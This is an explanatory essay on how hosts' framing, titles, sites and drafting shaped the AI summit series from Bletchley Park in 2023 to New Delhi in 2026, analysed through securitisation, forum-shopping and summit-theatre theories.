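# How symbolic framing and choice of venue shape international AI governance agendas

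## What AI summits are and what their hosts decide

AI summits are meetings at which heads of government, ministers, company executives and researchers discuss how governments should respond to artificial intelligence (AI). Governments have held four in a linked series since November 2023, and many of those present at each one have endorsed a joint text. At the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in England, governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. The UK government published their statement as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). By contrast, the declaration that governments endorsed at the latest summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, does not contain the word "risk". The Embassy of India in Belgrade has the full text and the list of endorsers on its website, under the title *AI Impact Summit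 Declaration, New Delhi* (2026).

A change of membership does not explain the difference. The Indian list includes the European Union and 26 of the 28 countries named in the Bletchley Declaration, among them the United States, China and the United Kingdom. Only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing.

The frame changed between Bletchley Park and New Delhi. A frame is a way of presenting an issue that selects a problem, a cause and a remedy and leaves others out. At Bletchley Park, the problem was that people might misuse very powerful models or lose control of them. The cause was that nobody fully understood what the models could do, and the remedy was shared research and safety testing. In New Delhi, the problem was unequal access to AI, the cause was a shortage of infrastructure, connectivity and skills, and the remedy was to spread the technology more widely. A government can hold both views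 at once, and 26 governments endorsed both.

Catastrophic risk is the possibility of very large harm from AI, through misuse or loss of human control. Existential risk is the extreme case that threatens humanity's survival. Present harms are the damage that deployed AI systems already do, such as discrimination, surveillance, fraud and job loss. In 2023 the British government adopted the term "frontier AI" for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable of the day. These categories overlap, since frontier models can also cause present harms such as discrimination and fraud.

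### Meetings that bind nobody

"Venue" can mean a site or a forum. A site is the building and city where a meeting takes place. A forum is the institution or process in which states meet, such as the United Nations (UN), the G7 group of rich democracies, or the AI summit series itself. When Britain invited governments to Bletchley Park, it chose a site and also started a new forum instead of taking the subject to an existing one.

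*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) describes the summits as having no permanent secretariat, no agreed membership rules and no authority to make decisions. One of the paper's main contributors, Henry de Zoete, led the British government's work on the Bletchley summit, so it is partly an insider's account and is favourable to the early meetings.

The texts are declarations, which are weaker than treaties. The Department of Justice Canada defines a treaty as a legally binding agreement between states, whereas a declaration is generally non-binding, may carry political or moral force, and does not go through signature and ratification. No court can hold a government to the Bletchley or New Delhi text. The European Union processed the New Delhi text as a non-binding instrument (NBI), and the cover note to the Council of the European Union's *Declaration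 to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026) carries the label "NBI procedure".

Velasco and colleagues see a different kind of pressure, which comes from holding summits repeatedly. In Seoul in 2024, companies promised to present their plans for managing risk at the next summit, in Paris, which gave them a deadline and an audience. The summits in the series, including the one due in 2027, are listed below.

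| Date | Site | Official name | Host | Approximate attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park, Buckinghamshire | AI Safety Summit | United Kingdom | 150 representatives |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Online (leaders); Korea Institute of Science and Technology, Seoul (ministers) | AI Seoul Summit | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | 21 delegations and 22 company figures at the ministers' session |
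| 10–11 February 2025 | Grand Palais, Paris | AI Action Summit | France | More than 1,000 |
| 16–21 February 2026 | Bharat Mandapam, New Delhi | AI Impact Summit | India | 600,000 recorded |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Palexpo, Geneva | Geneva AI Summit | Switzerland | Not yet held |

The attendance figures measure different things. The Bletchley figure comes from the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) and counts invited representatives. For Seoul, Asia Business Daily counted delegations in the ministers' room, although 27 countries and the European Union signed the ministers' statement, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The Paris and New Delhi figures come from Alanoca and Okolo's *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (2026), a commentary for the Brookings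 Institution, an American think tank. New Delhi was the first summit open to people without an invitation, so its total is a poor measure of how many people took part in the official talks.

### What a host controls

Agenda-setting is influence over which issues people discuss and decide, rather than over the decision itself. Summit hosts have a good deal of this influence. Velasco and colleagues observe that the host has set the agenda and chosen the participants each time, and that each summit's focus has largely followed the host's national priorities. Hosts make nine practical choices, and international relations scholars have several theories about why such choices matter.

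The host first chooses the meeting's name. "Safety" became "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in New Delhi, and the Swiss government has chosen "Geneva AI Summit", which has no such word. Katharina Frey, an AI adviser at the Swiss foreign ministry, said in ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026) that this name fits the country's value of neutrality. A delegate can raise loss of control more easily at a Safety Summit than at an Impact Summit, where they have to argue for its relevance.

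Before a summit, the host can publish a scope paper, which sets out what the meeting will and will not cover. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) is unusually explicit. Officials chose to focus on two categories of risk: misuse, for example in biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control over advanced systems. They openly excluded misinformation, bias and mass automation, leaving them to other international processes and national governments, because those processes were already under way and the summit should not duplicate them.

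The terms used in a scope paper can also affect what a summit covers. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who objected that "frontier model" is an "undefinable moving-target term" that shields existing models from regulation and attention. Strait was responding to an industry definition that covered only models exceeding the best then available. The British definition also includes models that match the best, so his criticism applies to it less fully. But it still excludes older and simpler systems that can cause harm now, such as software that ranks job applicants.

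The site affects how many people can attend and what they associate with the summit. The UK government's *About the AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) introduced Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked in the Second World War, as a significant place in the history of computer science. A small historic estate also gives a host a practical reason to invite few people. New Delhi's convention complex had room for crowds and exhibitors, and a photograph in Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) shows summit visitors queuing at an OpenAI stand for a printed AI-generated picture. Trade fairs are set up to display products, so a harm is featured only if an organisation runs a stand about it.

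Hosts also decide whom to invite. China attended the Bletchley summit and is named in its declaration. On the second day, a smaller group of leaders and companies discussed testing new models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, but not China. The choice of dates can also keep people away. Alanoca and Okolo report that Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House science office, complained that the New Delhi summit coincided with the Chinese Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. When no trade union or disability group attends, job losses and biased decisions on benefits will come up only if a government or company raises them.

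The host's programme divides the summit's time among subjects. For Bletchley, the UK government's day-by-day programme, also titled *AI Safety Summit* (2023), listed four roundtables on risk, in this order: misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of control, and the integration of frontier AI into society. The division of subjects probably mattered more than the order, because delegates were to split up between the roundtables. Catastrophic risk had most of the first three, while election disruption, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality shared the fourth. In New Delhi, according to Alanoca and Okolo, a panel on which Nelson and the journalist Karen Hao criticised the summit was held in a far-off room in the last session of the last day. A host can therefore include a harm in the programme and still give the discussion almost no audience.

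Drafting may be the host's strongest power, because little changes late in the process. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) shows that a version of the New Delhi text was circulating in Brussels on 10 February 2026, nine days before the date on the final declaration. That version has blanks for the number of countries and placeholders for their names, but otherwise it matches the final text except for corrections of spelling, grammar and punctuation. The cover note describes the draft as "revised", so governments may well have commented on an earlier version, though it is not clear who asked for what. Writing the first draft is still an advantage, because a harm already in the text stays unless somebody objects, while adding one requires a government to propose it and the others to accept it.

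Side events are meetings held around the official summit. Britain arranged four before its summit with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade body techUK, and said they would allow other important issues to be discussed. Around the New Delhi summit, researchers on AI ethics and safety met at gatherings outside the main programme, which Alanoca and Okolo describe as increasingly formal spaces for people whom the main agenda had sidelined. Side events allow people to discuss a harm during the summit week, but they also let a host respond to critics without including that harm in the declaration.

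Hosts also stage images, with mixed success. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, closed the Bletchley summit by holding a public conversation with the entrepreneur Elon Musk. The conversation was formally a separate event, but CSIS, a Washington think tank, judged in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* that it helped to put long-term risks at the forefront. The lasting image from New Delhi was of the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic failing to join hands, which no host would have planned. Pictures of leaders beside executives present AI as a matter between governments and developers, and they seldom include people harmed by AI systems.

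The last choice is who hosts next. Governments volunteer and there is no fixed procedure, so a host does not simply appoint its successor. Switzerland had prepared its offer in close collaboration with India and secured the funding before the New Delhi summit, where the final decision was due, according to the Swiss government's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028. Each host makes the other eight choices afresh, so the choice of successor can bring a neglected harm back onto the agenda or push a prominent one aside.

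Guests can push back against the host's decisions. The British scope paper left bias and misinformation to other forums, but participants at Bletchley called for action on current harms with the same energy and urgency as on frontier risks, and the British chair recorded the call in the official summary. The declaration also mentions fairness, privacy and bias mitigation, although Britain's framing determined what came first and what received the most detail.

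### Three claims about framing

Inferring "the world did this about AI" from "the host chose this frame" involves three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

One claim is that a summit's framing changes the text of its declaration. The natural test is to compare declarations, starting with counts of words such as "risk" and "safety". But the comparison has to allow for the host's reasons for choosing the framing. A government that cares most about development is likely to choose a title about impact and also to write a declaration about access, in which case the title did not cause the wording.

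Another claim is that framing changes which harms officials, companies, journalists and researchers spend their time on. Programmes, guest lists and press coverage are evidence for this, but declarations are poor evidence because a government can endorse one and then give the issue no further attention.

The hardest claim to establish is that a summit's framing changes the tests, budgets, institutions and laws that follow. At Bletchley, Britain launched what it called the world's first AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. The institute fits the summit's framing, but Britain already had a Frontier AI Taskforce before the summit, so the event may have influenced the timing of the launch more than the decision to create the institute.

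Wider politics complicates all of these claims. Alanoca and Okolo attribute the character of the Paris summit to President Donald Trump's first hundred days back in office, when his administration was enthusiastic about deregulation and hostile to talk of safety. France chose the summit's title and programme but had no control over American politics. There are only four summits to compare, each with a different lead host and in different political circumstances, so a shift in priorities from one to the next could come from the host, from events, or from both.

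## How international relations explains the effect of symbols and venues

Because there are so few summits to compare, researchers look for a mechanism, meaning a series of steps by which a summit's title or host city could change what governments do. They then look for evidence that each step happened. International relations scholars can draw on several mechanisms, some borrowed from communication studies, American politics and theatre.

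### Framing

Robert Entman, an American communication scholar, gave the standard account of framing in a 1993 article. In his account, a frame works by making some aspects of an issue more noticeable than others. It can present a problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a remedy, though a single sentence rarely presents all four.

Suppose a government announces an "AI Resilience Summit". The title suggests that the problem is fragile hospitals, banks and power grids, which AI-assisted attacks or faulty software could bring down. The cause is then poor preparation by the people who run those services, rather than the design of the models. The moral judgement that follows is that unprepared governments and operators are negligent, while the companies that release the models are not to blame. The remedy is backup systems, staff training and emergency drills. A delegate who wants companies to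 delay the release of a model would struggle to find an agenda item for the proposal.

The word "resilience" can be read in other ways. The same host could publish a scope paper that places a duty of resilience on developers, which would change both the cause and the remedy in the frame. A title is therefore weak evidence of a frame unless the programme and the draft declaration support the same frame.

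A summit's title can change a declaration only if officials notice it, give more weight to the considerations it brings to mind, and act on them when they negotiate. Psychologists have good evidence that wording can change the weight people give to a consideration. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. 72% chose the safer programme over a gamble when it was described as saving 200 people, but only 22% did when it was described as letting 400 die. The effect on summit negotiators is probably smaller because, unlike these participants, they have instructions from their capitals and hear rival frames all day. If a government asked for the same changes to a draft before and after it learned the summit's title, that would be good evidence that the title had not influenced its position.

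### Securitisation

Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat so grave that it justifies exceptional measures, and having an audience accept this. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, and *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) summarises its steps. A speaker claims that something valuable, called the referent object, faces an urgent danger to its survival, and asks for measures beyond ordinary politics. An audience then accepts or rejects the request. Success depends on persuasion rather than the true size of the danger, so a government can securitise a minor problem and fail to securitise a serious one.

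In securitisation theory, a host that warns of catastrophe has taken only the first step. Governments that endorse the warning have accepted its description of the danger, but they may still refuse exceptional measures such as emergency powers over private companies. The Bletchley Declaration did not bind its signatories to any such measures, so it is an incomplete case of securitisation.

The theory also explains how an issue reaches the agenda much better than it explains what governments do with it afterwards. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of the United States, the European Union and China, makes this point about AI. In China, officials treat threats as challenges to social stability and national development and respond with comprehensive, state-centred regulation. Other governments work through different institutions, so two governments could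 endorse the same statement about danger and then write very different rules.

Security language also takes more than one form. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells sort texts using a scheme they adapted from climate policy research. The last column below gives an invented example of each form.

| Kind of language | What the speaker describes | What it justifies | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Direct harm to something whose survival matters, often from a named opponent | Exceptional measures, including secrecy | A rival state is about to use AI to shut down our power grid |
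| Risk | Conditions that could lead to harm | Precautions and safety margins | Cheap AI tools make attacks on power grids easier |
| Normal politics | A matter that governments can adjust and bargain over | Trade-offs with other goods | Stricter software checks would make electricity slightly dearer |

They applied the scheme to 25 American "speech acts" (official documents and public statements) from government bodies, technical and scientific organisations and experts, and two news outlets, CNN and *The New York Times*. The researchers labelled passages with thirty codes, counted how often each code appeared, and recorded which codes appeared together.

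The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, mostly used threat language in its 2019 interim report, while President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mostly used risk language. The commission's report referred to China 696 times. The "militarization" code made up 10.67% of all codings in the report and 1.60% in the order, while "regulation" made up 3.34% and 20.32%. Two of the 25 texts coded used neither kind of language, and the researchers classed them as normal politics.

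Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that an institution's mandate shapes its language. This is plausible, since a national security commission's job is to consider adversaries. But the two documents also date from different administrations, so the contrast could reflect the president's politics as much as the institution's mandate. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells consider this possibility and find the evidence inconclusive, partly because a 2020 executive order from Donald Trump's first term also leaned towards risk language. They also selected government documents that explicitly discussed AI in connection with security, risk or emerging threats, so the sample cannot show how common such language is in American politics generally.

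The distinction between risk and threat language still matters for summits, because a host can take a danger seriously without naming an enemy. Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between researchers, warned of catastrophic risk to humanity and proposed research and international governance. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class their statements as risk language. The 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and they class it as threat language. China could sign a declaration in either style, but would be unlikely to sign one that described China as the threat.

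Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer risk language to threat language because it fits more easily with ordinary regulation and international cooperation, but they warn that it can make insecurity feel permanent. Officials can stop using threat language when the threat ends, but they can go on managing a risk for decades.

### Threats to all of humanity

The referent object is usually a state. Buzan and Wæver use the term macrosecuritisation for cases where a speaker presents a danger to something larger, such as humanity, and groups many smaller security concerns under that danger. *Existential security* (Sears, 2020) builds on this idea to propose a security policy that would protect humanity's survival through mutual restraint and resilience. States and global institutions would be the main actors, and the policy's timescale would include future generations.

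Governments have seldom behaved this way, and Sears's 2023 doctoral dissertation tries to explain why. As Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells summarise the argument, the outcome depends on which account of security prevails among the great powers. If leaders mainly see a danger to humanity, they may reach a consensus. If they mainly see a danger from each other, they put national power first and think restraint would help a rival. Buzan and Wæver offer a reason why the national account tends to win: a state has a clearly defined opponent, which strengthens its people's sense of belonging together, while humanity as a whole has none.

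Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) explain the same failures differently. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, they examine the talks on international control of atomic energy in the 1940s and the climate negotiations of 1987–1992. They argue that a world of sovereign states inclines policymakers to "eternalize" a danger, or treat it as something humanity can live with indefinitely. On this account, even governments on good terms would tend to settle for managing the problem.

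Timing may also matter. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) uses the history of the atomic bomb to argue that dangerous technologies arrive before people agree on how dangerous they are. By the time people agree, governments and companies have organised themselves around the technology, which makes it hard to remove. *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, which summarises the paper, notes that leading scientists and many politicians called for international control of atomic energy, or even world government. These proposals only half persuaded President Harry Truman, and Stalin seems never to have considered them.

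These explanations lead to different expectations about AI. If Sears is right, summits should be less likely to produce restraint as talk of national competition increases. Uchaev and Kvartalnov's argument implies that commitments will be weak even when rivalry eases. If timing is decisive, the earliest summits matter most, although governments have the least evidence about the technology then. Uchaev and Kvartalnov report that no attempt to macrosecuritise nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded. Without successes to compare with the failures, it is hard to tell which obstacle was decisive, and therefore which explanation is right.

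States that act for their own national security can also make other countries safer. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a state that fears AI-assisted biological weapons and requires developers to limit what their models can do in biology. They add that states first gave up their biological weapons programmes out of national self-interest and only later negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. A summit that appeals to national interests may therefore achieve more than one that appeals only to humanity.

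A more basic objection is about who speaks for humanity. Hobson and Corry (2023), in a response also titled *Existential security*, argue that Sears applies to the whole planet a way of thinking that developed around the sovereign state. Someone has to decide who counts as humanity, what threatens it and which emergency measures are acceptable, and the most powerful states are best placed to do so. The result could be "the practices of a global security elite" working within existing international hierarchies. Hobson and Corry also worry about replacing threats with risks. A threat is direct and looming, but almost any research or technology could create conditions for some future harm, so protective measures have no obvious stopping point. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which they read as leading towards pervasive global surveillance.

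Hobson and Corry warn of this danger but do not document a case in which a government seized power in this way. Their argument suggests checking, after a summit, whether those who invoked humanity's survival gained new authority and who had a say in that. At Bletchley, for example, only a small group of governments and companies took part in the session on testing new models. Hobson and Corry's objection would apply strongly if such a group made rules for everyone else, but less if it only agreed to test its own members' products.

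### Forum shopping

Securitisation is about what a speaker says. A government can also improve its chances by forum shopping, which means taking an issue to the institution whose members and rules favour its position.

The idea draws on research on American domestic politics. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that the public image of a policy and the institution that controls it affect each other. For years, a specialised federal commission and a friendly congressional committee oversaw civilian nuclear power, which the public associated with progress. Critics who lost there took their case to other committees, state regulators and the courts, where people cared more about safety and the environment. Hearings there produced bad publicity, which gave more officials a reason to get involved.

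Marc Busch applied the idea of forum shopping to trade in a 2007 article on disputes over Mexican brooms and Canadian magazines. A government with a complaint could often choose between the World Trade Organization (WTO) and a regional body such as the one created by the North American Free Trade Agreement. Busch argued that governments consider the precedent a ruling would set as well as their chance of winning. A government with policies similar to those it is challenging may avoid a WTO ruling, because other countries could later use the ruling against it.

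AI summits don't issue rulings, so Busch's argument applies only partly. Their closest equivalent to a precedent is an agreed phrase that governments can quote in the next negotiation. Karen Alter and Sophie Meunier's 2009 work on "regime complexity" fits AI better. They studied fields in which several international institutions overlap and none ranks above the others. In these fields, governments can choose among forums, move rule-making from one to another, or deliberately create inconsistent rules to weaken an agreement they dislike.

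The UN, the G7, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the summit series all deal with AI, and none can overrule the rest. A summit host therefore has a respectable reason to leave a harm off the agenda when other forums cover it, as Britain did with bias and misinformation in 2023. The exclusion does little damage if those forums have the members, money and authority to act, but otherwise the harm may get no serious attention anywhere.

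To show that a government went forum shopping, a researcher needs evidence that the government had a real alternative, knew how the forums' members and rules differed, and chose the forum that suited it. A government that makes the same proposal in every forum is campaigning, not forum shopping. Moving a forum to a new site is not forum shopping either, and the AI summit remained the same forum when it moved from Paris to New Delhi.

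### Summits as performance

Negotiated texts are often thin, so some scholars look elsewhere for a summit's effect. In *Summit theatre* (2011), Carl Death studied two environmental summits, Johannesburg in 2002 and Copenhagen in 2009. He argues that summits commonly called failures for producing no new agreement still help to govern, because leaders on stage show a global audience what responsible conduct looks like and who has the authority to define it. Governments, companies and citizens may then copy the example without being legally obliged to.

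The example a summit sets can include practical remedies. In a book on the Johannesburg summit, Death argues that it firmly established carbon trading and partnerships between governments, companies and civil society as main ways of dealing with environmental crises. If he is right, the summit made some remedies look normal even though it added little law. Some of South Africa's largest protests since the end of apartheid also took place during the summit, so part of the audience rejected the performance. A sceptic would ask whether carbon trading was already spreading and would have continued to do so without Johannesburg.

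*Diplomacy as Theatre* (Shimazu, 2011) gives the most complete reconstruction of a staged summit, the 1955 meeting of 29 Asian and African delegations in Bandung, Indonesia. It treats the city as the stage, the delegates as actors, and the local people, national publics and world press as audiences. Indonesian officials spent four months preparing. They created a conference zone, renovated fourteen hotels, borrowed houses and new cars from wealthy residents, and gave the heads of delegations brightly coloured cars so that crowds could spot them.

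Eleven days before the opening, President Sukarno renamed the main venue Gedung Merdeka, or Freedom Building. It had begun in 1895 as a social club for the Dutch colonial elite. He also renamed streets, and the city government complained that he had not consulted it. The architect who renovated the building in 1921 had taught Sukarno and remained close to him. The new name turned a colonial building into a symbol of independence, but Sukarno's attachment to the architect makes it hard to read the choice as a simple rejection of the colonial past.

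The conference's best-known image came from an attempt to avoid traffic congestion. Officials asked delegates to walk the last fifty or hundred metres from their hotels. Delegations set off in national groups, many in national dress, and crowds cheered them along what Shimazu calls the "Merdeka Walk". Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, at first went straight inside, then realised his mistake and came back out to wave. Kofi Annan and others re-enacted the walk fifty years later. A powerful symbol can therefore begin as a practical arrangement, and a researcher who worked only from the photographs might wrongly conclude that the host had planned the symbolism.

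Shimazu argues that Bandung's value was essentially symbolic, since the conference produced few tangible results. The symbolism reached audiences in different forms, with local newspapers describing a festival and the American magazine *LIFE* dwelling on quarrels between delegations. The later journal version, *Diplomacy As Theatre* (Shimazu, 2013), concludes that Indonesia's role as host significantly influenced the script. This supports the view that hosts can shape what a meeting comes to mean, but it is weaker evidence that they can change what governments do afterwards.

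A host city also has its own associations. Shimazu (2012), in *Places in Diplomacy*, notes that historians use "at Versailles" or "at The Hague" as shorthand for whole negotiations, and that Geneva's reputation for neutrality can make participants feel less constrained. But officials chose Bandung partly for its mild climate and its good hotels and halls. A host's choice can be attributed to a site's associations only if there is evidence that the host considered them.

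Scholars disagree about whether leaders only use performance to get what they already want, or whether performance also shapes what they want. Day and Wedderburn (2022), in *Wrestlemania! Summit Diplomacy and Foreign Policy Performance after Trump*, find the first view in Todd Hall's work on "emotional diplomacy", in which governments display anger or sympathy as a strategy. Day and Wedderburn argue that performance also helps to create governments' identities and interests.

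If display is only a tactic, a government that poses as a leader on AI safety at a summit should want the same things afterward as it did before. If performance creates interests, the government may start to fund safety work because its officials have come to see the country as a leader in the field. A change in priorities after the summit would fit the view that performance creates interests, unless an election or a new minister caused it.

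Day and Wedderburn illustrate their argument with the 2018 meeting between Trump and the North Korean leader Kim Jong-Un in Singapore. They reconstructed the events from news reports, memoirs, videos and other material, and described them in terms from professional wrestling, including "heel" (the villain) and "kayfabe" (the shared pretence that a staged contest is real). The comparison draws attention to aggression and showmanship that conventional accounts of diplomacy leave out. Day and Wedderburn call the case a "plausibility probe", meaning that it illustrates the theory without testing it against rival explanations.

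Theories of performance explain more about the speeches and photographs at a summit than about the routine work on its declaration. In a passage that Day and Wedderburn quote, Erik Ringmar separates performances, which exist for an audience, from routine practices, which people judge by whether they are done correctly. Ringmar writes that there is a correct way to drive a bus but no correct way to play Hamlet. Much of the work on a declaration is closer to routine practice, as officials circulate drafts, check instructions and correct punctuation. In *The Problem with Performativity*, Ringmar also notes that many scholars find the theatre metaphor itself problematic, though people have long described states as "actors" on a "world stage".

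Ku (2022), in *Summit Diplomacy as Theatre of Sovereignty Contestation*, connects summits with political spectators and social movements. *Summitry as the social international* (2025) argues that the performance creates its own audience, and links this to vicarious identification, in which people feel a leader's or country's standing as partly their own. A host could in this way build public support at home for an AI policy without persuading any foreign negotiators. This effect will be small if hardly anyone outside specialist circles follows the summit.

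Hosts may also have motives that have little to do with a summit's subject. *The Production and Performance of Status* (2024) draws on behind-the-scenes observation of the 2018 G7 summit in Charlevoix, Canada, focusing on the host's scenario handbook, command centre and media centre. It argues that hosting earns a country status because a summit is complex and could go badly wrong. This argument also suggests that an AI summit host that mainly wants a smooth event may leave off the agenda any harm that guests would argue about, whatever its own view of the danger.

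*Logos in Global Summitry* argues that the G7's annual logos help an informal group look like a lasting institution and let each host advertise itself. Like the G7, the AI summit series has no permanent secretariat, so a recognisable name and design may help to hold it together. This would explain why a host might keep the series' identity while changing its priorities, but not which harms the host chose to prioritise.

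### Shared pictures of the future

The ideas presented at a summit may be much older than the summit itself. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and society, calls some of these ideas sociotechnical imaginaries. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, quote her definition of them as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people expect science and technology to support. Agencies, budgets and laws come to depend on an imaginary, so it lasts longer than a frame, which may last for only one speech.

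Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, whose work Oldenburg and Papyshev review, describe how this happens. They compared AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, although their plans for it differed. Once a government has promised a particular future and spent money on it, it needs to earn a return on that investment and fulfil the promise, which makes changing course harder. A summit can strengthen this process by giving leaders an occasion to repeat the promise in public.

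People within one political system can still hold rival imaginaries. Another study in the review, by Onur Bakiner, analysed 302 responses to the EU's draft AI Act and found that groups disagreed about what AI is and how far law should guide it. Oldenburg and Papyshev's own analysis compares three texts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that misaligned superintelligence would wipe out humanity and wants international limits. The investor Marc Andreessen sees technology as the way to abundance and regulation as an obstacle. The Distributed AI Research Institute wants marginalised communities to help design technology and to be free to refuse harmful systems.

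These differences affect whom a host would invite and what the host would count as success. A host who shares Andreessen's picture would count an investment deal, while one closer to the Distributed AI Research Institute might count the cancellation of a harmful system. But we cannot tell from three manifestos which picture governments have adopted. Applying Jasanoff's definition to existential risk also stretches it, because it concerns desirable futures rather than feared ones.

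An imaginary should be a vision that is hard to abandon. If a new government can drop it within weeks and redirect budgets and agencies without much resistance, it was probably closer to a slogan. If officials keep funding the same projects under a new summit title, the older vision explains policy better than the title does.

### What each method can show about cause

Researchers use different kinds of evidence for these theories, and few of them show on their own that a symbol changed a decision.

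| Method | What researchers examine | What it can show about cause | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourse analysis | The meaning of speeches, titles and declarations | Which problems and remedies a text makes easy to discuss | Cannot show that anyone decided differently because of the text |
| Text counts | How often words or themes appear | When wording changed, and by how much | Misses synonyms, and many causes can produce the same change |
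| Archives | Drafts, minutes, letters, newspapers and memoirs | Who proposed something, when, and for what stated reason | Governments release records late and selectively |
| Observation | The preparations and the event itself | How hosts try to produce an effect | Needs access and usually covers one summit |
| Interviews | Participants' accounts | Reasons that nobody wrote down | People forget, and they take credit |
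| Experiments | Reactions to wording that researchers assign at random | That the wording caused a difference | Participants seldom resemble negotiators |

The order of events is often the most useful evidence. Suppose a paragraph about delaying model releases disappears from the draft declaration of a hypothetical AI Resilience Summit. If it disappeared before officials discussed the summit's title, the title cannot be the cause. If it disappeared later, the title is a possible cause, but so is an objection from a powerful government. Meeting minutes showing that a drafter cut the paragraph because it did not belong at a "resilience" summit would be far stronger evidence. Researchers call this reconstruction of events process tracing, and it works best when they look just as hard for evidence of the rival explanation.

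Archives are particularly useful for correcting stories about intention. Shimazu used Indonesian newspapers and other local publications from the time to trace the Bandung walk to traffic control. Memoirs need to be read with more care. Indonesia's prime minister, Ali Sastroamidjojo, later wrote that hosting the conference had been his initiative, which may be true, but politicians have a reason to claim such credit. Interviews about AI summits raise the same problem, since the officials who know most about a decision often have a reputation to protect.

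Word counts are quick to produce but easy to misread. The New Delhi declaration doesn't contain the word "risk", but the governments there still called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI, a concern that counting "risk" would miss. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells reduce this problem by coding themes and checking which ones occur together, although the researcher must then judge what each passage means. A second person can code the same passages without seeing the first person's labels to show how much the result depends on that judgement.

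Experiments give the clearest evidence of cause because they randomly assign participants to different wordings. However, most are surveys of the public, who do not negotiate declarations. A more realistic test would give officials or trained diplomats the same draft under different summit titles and compare the amendments they propose. The participants would still know that the result would not affect their governments.

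## Bletchley Park, 2023: codebreaking and catastrophic risk

Bletchley Park is a Victorian country house about 45 miles north-west of London. During the Second World War, mathematicians, cryptographers, chess masters and crossword enthusiasts worked there to read German military messages. Their most famous success was against Enigma, a machine that produced a constantly changing cipher. Alan Turing built on Polish codebreakers' work to design the "bombe", a machine that helped to crack Enigma. The codebreakers used another machine, Colossus, against the Lorenz cipher, which Hitler used to communicate with his generals. The Star's *The UK's AI summit is taking place at Bletchley Park* describes Colossus as the first programmable digital computer. The staff had sworn to keep their work secret, and most of the British public learned of it only in the 1970s.

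In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) reduced this history to two achievements. He said that codebreakers including "the British genius Alan Turing" had cracked Enigma at Bletchley Park, and that the world's first electronic computer had run there. He left out the Polish contribution, and a listener could easily have thought that the computer broke Enigma. He then called AI today's greatest breakthrough and said there could be "nowhere more fitting" for the world to meet.

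### What the site suggests

As ministers told it, the Bletchley story is about a small group of brilliant people, led by Britain, who use science to overcome a grave danger. Applied to AI, the story makes a laboratory that tests models look like the natural remedy, but it has no obvious place for harms such as an algorithm unfairly refusing someone a loan.

The clearest link between the site and catastrophic risk is in the opening address, *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*. Donelan, the technology secretary, admitted that some of the risks on the programme were "contentious and polarizing". She justified discussing them with a remark by I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing at Bletchley: "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." The UK government used the same quotation in the founding paper of its AI Safety Institute.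 The venue let ministers cite an authority from its own history for taking speculative dangers seriously, although they could have quoted Good anywhere.

British leadership was an explicit theme. In the government's announcement of the site on 24 August 2023, *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November*, Donelan said the backdrop would "reaffirm our historic leadership" in overseeing new technologies. Matt Clifford, one of the summit's two chief organisers, described current AI systems as "descendants" of the early computers at Bletchley and presented the summit as a British-led effort to face their risks. These statements show that ministers and officials wanted the public to notice the site's associations, but they don't reveal which other sites the government considered or why it rejected them.

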